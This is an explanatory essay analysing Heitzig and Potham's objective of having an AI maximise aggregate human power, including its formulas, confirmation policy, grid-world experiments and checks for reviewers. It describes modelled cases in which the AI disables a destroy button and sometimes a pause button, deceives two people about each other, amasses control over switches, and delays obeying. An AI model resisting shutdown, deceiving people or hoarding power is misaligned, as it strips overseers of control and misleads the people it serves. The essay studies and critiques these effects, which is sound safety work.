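The AI loses 1 by returning the key and saves the other program 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The AI loses 8 by letting the other program go first, and the other program gains 8, so the AI does that only if α₂ exceeds 1.

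The AI will therefore still harm others if the task reward is large enough relative to the weight. If returning the key reduced the AI's reward by 100 instead of 1, it would keep the key at any weight below 1.1. A large weight also has drawbacks. In another example, the AI gave one neighbour a weight of 10 and spent 50 on a fence to protect that neighbour's garden, which forced a third party to take a longer route.

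Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out several other weaknesses. An AI that expects others to do badly after it finishes may avoid finishing, because the penalty arrives only at the end. The researchers prove that this cannot happen if every step gives the AI a negative reward and it does not discount future rewards. The AI can also make up for harm to some people by helping others. People's rewards may have very different scales, and the designers still need a realistic set of value functions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) addresses the related problem of training an AI to help others without an external reward for doing so.

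### Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective

An AI whose only objective is human power needs no exchange rate, but it does need a rule for comparing power now with power later, and certain power with uncertain power. Heitzig and Potham start from the aggregate power of all the people at each moment, P, and define long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ].

P_t is aggregate power t steps from now. Each step contributes 2^(−ηP_t), which is large when people have little power. The AI discounts these contributions by γ_r, adds them up for each possible future, and averages the totals over those futures (E). The minus sign and the logarithm turn the average back into bits of power.

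Suppose people will have 1 bit of power this year and 3 bits next year. With η = 1 and no discounting, this counts the same as 1.68 bits in both years, although the average is 2. With η = 2, it counts the same as 1.46 bits in both years. A larger η therefore makes the AI avoid periods of low power more strongly. A larger ρ likewise makes it avoid the risk of low power more strongly. With η = 1, a coin toss between 1 bit and 3 bits counts the same as a certain 1.68 bits if ρ = 1, and a certain 1.46 bits if ρ = 2.

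Seven parameters now affect the AI's choices:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γ_h | Goals that take people longer to reach count for more |
| ζ | Reliable abilities count for more |
| ξ | People with little power count for more |
| γ_r | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| η | Periods of low power count for more |
| ρ | Uncertain prospects count for less |
| β_r | The AI picks the top-scoring action more consistently |

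The axioms permit formulas that make the AI avoid uneven and uncertain power, treat both neutrally, or favour both. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that avoids them because they wanted an AI with those priorities. Setting ρ to 1 is practical because the AI can then calculate L one step at a time.

The formula can rate a future that ends early above one that continues, because every further moment adds to the sum and so lowers L. New people lower the aggregate through a similar flaw. If people have 1 bit at every step for ever, then with η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99 the sum is 50 and L is −5.6. If the model stops after one step, the sum is 0.5 and L is 1. Designers can prevent this by modelling the end of the world as a state that lasts for ever and leaves people with 0 bits. L is then −6.6, which is worse than continuing, as it should be. Heitzig and Potham model the AI's own destruction as a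 lasting state of this kind in their example of a destroy button, but a designer who forgot to do the same for human extinction would give the AI a reason to cause it.

### Why the AI maximises softly

Heitzig and Potham's AI chooses its actions by soft maximisation, as the people in their model do. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the AI is 2^β_r times as likely to choose it. With β_r = 5, that is 32 times as likely, so the AI chooses the higher-scoring of two actions 97% of the time. If the scores differ by only a tenth of a bit, it chooses the higher-scoring one 59% of the time.

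The AI uses soft maximisation because the measure will almost certainly omit some aspects of power, and the AI's model of the world will contain mistakes. An AI that pushed the score as high as possible could drive the omitted aspects very low. Soft maximisation also leaves some room for exploration.

This softness protects people only from small errors in the score. If an error makes a harmful action look 3 bits better than a harmless one, an AI with β_r = 5 is about 33,000 times as likely to choose the harmful one. Softness also makes the AI sometimes choose actions it correctly considers worse. If there is one good action and a hundred that are each one bit worse, it picks one of the worse ones 76% of the time. A lower β_r guards better against such errors but makes the AI choose worse actions more often.

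### How often the AI asks for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham work out how many times their AI should ask people to confirm an order. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI commits to acting once it has received k matching answers in a row (the order and k − 1 confirmations). If the answers do not match, the person starts again. Each answer takes one step, and γ_h is 0.99, so delays slightly reduce the person's capability.

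With an error rate of ε, a round succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, leads to the wrong action with probability ε^k, and otherwise has to be repeated. Adding up the chances of success in every possible round, with the delays, gives

C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k]).

| Matching answers needed (k) | Chance of the wrong action | Average number of steps | Capability, C |
|---|---|---|---|
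| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

Capability is highest at k = 2, where the person gives an order and confirms it once. A second confirmation would prevent most of the remaining errors, but the extra delay would reduce capability slightly more than those errors do. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended two confirmations because they did not count the delay in the final, successful round.

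The calculation assumes that a person who gives a wrong order is no more likely than anyone else to confirm it, but many people click "yes" without reading. If the confirmation always repeats the order, it prevents no errors and lowers C from 0.891 to 0.882, so the AI should not ask. The formula also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. The AI would ask the same number of times before making coffee as before deleting someone's photographs, unless it also valued the person's future power.

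An AI that values future power has a further reason to ask, because the person keeps the choice between A and B while the AI waits. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey eventually, since a person whose orders never take effect cannot reach either goal. But it would gain something from each delay, as the hoarding AI does.

### Pausing the AI and destroying it

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their AI would let people switch it off. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work, and each working button gives the person one more option. The AI expects the person to pause it in 1% of steps and, if the destroy button works, to destroy it with a probability of 1% at each step.

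With ξ = η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the AI does best by minimising the discounted average of 1 divided by the number of goals the person can reach. (The 2026 paper describes these quantities as bits, but its formulas fit numbers of goals.)

| Working buttons | Average of 1/goals (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01000 |
| Pause | 0.00991 |
| Pause and destroy | 0.01046 |

The AI therefore enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. The person nearly always benefits from being able to pause the AI, and a pause puts ten goals out of their reach only briefly. The destroy button also adds an option, but the person would probably use it within 70 steps and then lose the AI's help permanently. The AI would enable the destroy button only if it thought the person was very unlikely to press it.

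Heitzig and Potham note that the AI will also disable the pause button if people use it too often or depend too heavily on the AI. In this example, it does so if they would pause it in 10% of steps. Even at 1%, it does so if they can reach fewer than about 49 goals on their own. (The 2025 paper put that threshold at about 1, but the later formulas give 49.)

The exception covers more cases as the AI becomes more capable. If a person can reach 10,000 goals with the AI and 100 without it, the AI enables the pause button only if they would use it less than about once in a million steps. This is because the button adds just one option to the 10,000, while a single pause removes 99% of them. So the finding that the AI usually permits pausing applies mainly when people can reach nearly as many goals without the AI.

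The model gives this result because the person pauses the AI at random and the AI is always helpful. People mostly want a pause button for when an AI has gone wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will become corrupt and start to minimise human power, which they represent by reversing the sign of its score. This would make both buttons more valuable. But Harms's measure failed because of a minus sign, so this sign reversal needs careful testing before anyone relies on it.

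### Deceiving people and gaining power

The 2025 paper gives a numerical example of the AI's reason to mislead people about each other. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

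Two people with accurate beliefs could settle into an outcome where only one cooperates. But if the AI convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds 3/4 of the time instead of the 1/3 they expected. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, aggregate power rises from −3.32 bits to −1.83 bits.

The AI could also gain more power than it gives. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each with ten switches that control different parts of the world. In each box, people can read the labels on four switches, and only the AI can read the other six. The AI hands over the four that people can use and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would waste time. After ten boxes, people control 40 switches and the AI controls 60. The AI does not want the extra switches for their own sake and normally leaves them alone, but it would use them if doing so would open the next box.

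Soft maximisation makes this more dangerous. If some switches would destroy the world, an AI that occasionally chooses bad actions has some chance of using one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but make fewer when it acts. It would then stop opening boxes sooner.

They are not sure that either effect is undesirable, because each occurs only when it raises human power as the AI measures it. This argument is circular, because it uses the measure to justify the measure's own effects. The two deceived people reach their goals more often on average, and the one who would have done worse gains a great deal. But they can no longer base their decisions on the truth, and the measure gives no separate weight to that loss. The example also ends before they discover the deception. If they then stop believing the AI, it can no longer help them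 with warnings or advice. An AI that helped them make a binding agreement would achieve the same 3/4 without lying.

The case for tolerating an AI that becomes powerful by accident is stronger, since people in the example gain 40 switches they would not otherwise have had. However, their measured power depends on the AI continuing to follow its present policy. If a fault or an attacker changes that policy, the 60 switches determine how much damage the AI can do. Separate limits on the AI's abilities, such as those in AUP, would address this risk, but the AI would then provide somewhat less help.

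### What the experiments have tested

Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained an AI with this kind of objective in one small grid world. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, but only the AI could fetch the key. The AI did not know which square the person wanted and counted every open square as a possible goal.

The researchers first trained the simulated person to reach each possible goal, with extra rewards for getting closer to it. They then fixed that behaviour and trained the AI to raise the person's long-term power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, β_r = 5 and both discount rates at 0.99. In all five runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way.

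The AI had to learn several steps in the right order without a reward for any of them, so the experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help. Heitzig and Potham call it a proof of concept. The five runs test whether the training is repeatable, but they all used the same map, so they don't test whether the behaviour carries over to other maps. The map had only one person and one door, so the AI also could not help one person at another's expense, the way the assistants in Disempower-Grid did.

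*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a double-blind study in which eighteen people wrote code with two language model assistants that suggested how to continue it. One was trained with an empowerment objective, which taught it to stop when it was no longer confident about what the person would type next. The other was a baseline model.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) preferred the empowerment assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the baseline's, and tended to delete less of the text they accepted from it.

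This study is better evidence about human users than any simulation, but it concerns a much narrower idea than average optimal value. An assistant that completes only obvious text leaves decisions to the programmer, which probably explains why people liked it. The study compared users' enjoyment and the text they accepted, but not the range of programs they could write. An assistant that stops early could also omit an unfamiliar suggestion that would have let someone do something new.

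### Why larger problems are harder

In a small grid world, a computer can consider every goal. In the real world it would have to take a sample, which may miss every goal a person can reach. If a person can reach a thousand of a million possible goals, about 90% of random samples of a hundred goals will include none of them. The AI would then estimate that this person has no power, and the aggregate would give them infinite priority. Heitzig and Potham consider adding a small constant to prevent this, but the smaller the constant, the larger the possible error.

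Random errors in the AI's estimates can also make people look more powerful than they are. Suppose a person reaches a goal half the time, and the AI estimates this from ten simulated attempts. With ζ = 2, the goal should add 0.5² = 0.25 to the total. The squared estimate averages 0.275, because an overestimate adds more than an equally large underestimate takes away. With one attempt, the average is 0.5, twice the true value. An AI that multiplied two independent estimates instead of squaring one would avoid this bias.

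Even a correct model can give several values for a person's power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person repeatedly chooses between an action that gives a reward and one that ends the rewards for good. The appeal of the rewarded action depends on how reliably the person expects to choose it later. At one level of rationality, the equations hold if the person chooses it 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Measured power would then depend on which solution the computer found. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase of their training method to settle on a stable answer in larger problems, but they are less certain about the second phase.

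A general-purpose AI would also have to learn its model of the world from data, and choosing the plan that looks best favors plans that the model overrates. Suppose a hundred plans would all leave a person with the same power, but the AI's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. On average, the plan it chooses will look about 1.25 bits better than it is. If the person can reach each outcome with certainty, they have only about 42% as many options as the AI believes. The overestimate grows as the AI considers more plans. The "wishful thinking" that Heitzig and Potham warn about can arise this way without any intention to deceive.

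The AI's actions can also hide its mistakes. If the AI wrongly predicts that a man cannot manage his own pension and so never offers him the choice, no evidence will ever show that he could have.

Channel-capacity empowerment is an appealing substitute because it does not need a list of goals, but it can favour an AI that is less useful for the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four possible goals and three steps. An AI that lets the person flip seven switches irrelevant to every goal gives them 9 bits of empowerment, while an AI that lets them reach any of the four goals gives them 3.7 bits.

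They also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so useless options like the switches could not occur. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a bound that generally rises with Heitzig and Potham's individual power. The two rankings still disagreed on roughly a fifth of all pairs of states. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating their measures in larger models and testing the approach.

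### Checks a reviewer should demand

A reviewer should ask the developers to do the following before an AI's decisions depend on a measure of human power:

1. Publish the goals and their weights, the baseline, the model of human behaviour, the list of people and the value of every parameter. Then repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives, including a goal list that splits some goals into several versions. If the AI's preferred action changes, somebody should justify the choice that changed it.

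2. Score the hoarder, the mind-reader and the saboteur in a world that includes outcomes that are bad for everyone. All three must score clearly lower than the obedient servant.

3. Compare predicted power with what volunteers with assigned goals achieve beside the AI. Test the plans the AI selects, because those are the ones it is most likely to overrate, and do not use the AI's own model to judge success.

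4. Measure the power of people outside the objective, and compare the AI with an ordinary assistant and with one that simply keeps out of the way.

5. Test the pause button repeatedly as the AI becomes more useful, including with people who pause it often. Zero failures in 300 independent tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, which is far too high for a system that many people depend on.

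6. Predict what people can still do without the AI before turning it off to find out, so that a loss of skills shows up as an error in the developers' model.

7. Give an independent team the code and a reward for finding a policy that raises the score while leaving people worse off. If the team finds one, the developers should repair the measure and have a different team try again.
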